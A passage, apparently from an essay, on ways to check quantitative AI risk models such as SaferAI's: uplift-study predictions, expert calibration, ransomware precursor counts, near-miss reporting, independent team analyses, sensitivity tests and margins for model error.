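AI risk analysts can test their estimates for individual steps without waiting for enough disasters to check the total. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies take place. Suppose one analyst predicts that 20% of novices with AI will complete a task, another predicts 40%, and 30 out of 80 succeed. That result is about 600 times as likely under the second prediction. An experiment of this size could therefore settle a disagreement that would change the total risk estimate by a factor of two.

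The same approach can test whether experts are overconfident. If an expert gives 50 ranges and is 90% confident in each, about five should miss the true value. If the errors were independent, a well-calibrated expert would have ten or more misses only about 2% of the time. That many misses would be a reason to widen the expert's other ranges, including those that nobody can test.

SaferAI has made one prediction that outsiders might be able to check. One of its models predicts a large rise in "double extortion" attacks, which both steal and encrypt files, once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. But groups such as Cl0p are moving from double extortion to theft alone, so the number of double extortion attacks could fall even if AI is making criminals more productive. A fair test would have to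 count theft-only attacks as well.

Incomplete attacks could serve as precursors. In the five-step example, 1,000 attempts should produce about 200 that pass the first step, 40 that pass the second and eight that pass the third, but 0.3 complete attacks. If 80 attempts passed the second step, analysts would know that their estimates for the early steps were too low, long before enough attacks had succeeded to show it. They would still know little about the last steps, which is also the main limitation of reactor precursors.

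Such a test needs a count of all attempts, not just those that made the news. AI companies can see some attempts in their own usage records, but not what people do with downloaded models. Companies may also hesitate to report near misses that could lead to lawsuits. The workshop paper suggests legal protection for those who report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. Its example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines were reluctant to share data with their regulator.

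Several teams could also analyse the same AI scenario, first separately and then with the same data, as the European chemical teams did. Their agreement would count as evidence only if they used different experts and methods. SaferAI simulated five experts with one language model, so those experts do not meet that standard. Their answers varied less than the human experts' answers, but this may only mean that the simulated experts resembled one another.

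The expert time required will limit how many scenarios can be modelled this way. SaferAI approached 43 specialists to find nine for its human study, and says that a single risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. It also tried a less demanding check on its figures by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and an expert's ability to spot figures that look wrong doesn't show that the original figures were right.

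Analysts can also test how sensitive a result is to its inputs. If doubling one factor hardly changes the estimated total, they can focus on the others. They should not rely on a ranking of two safeguards if a small change in an input reverses it. These tests require no accident data, but they cannot detect a scenario missing from the model.

Published ranges should therefore include an allowance for what the model leaves out. SaferAI's ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the model is wrong. NASA's proposed ratios would require a fivefold margin for a rushed project with new technology. If a regulator applied that margin to a limit of 1% a year on a catastrophe, the calculated risk would have to be below 0.2% a year. Those ratios come mainly from spaceflight, so an AI developer would have to justify its own margin. It would also have to add a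 separate amount for routes to the catastrophe that the model may have missed.
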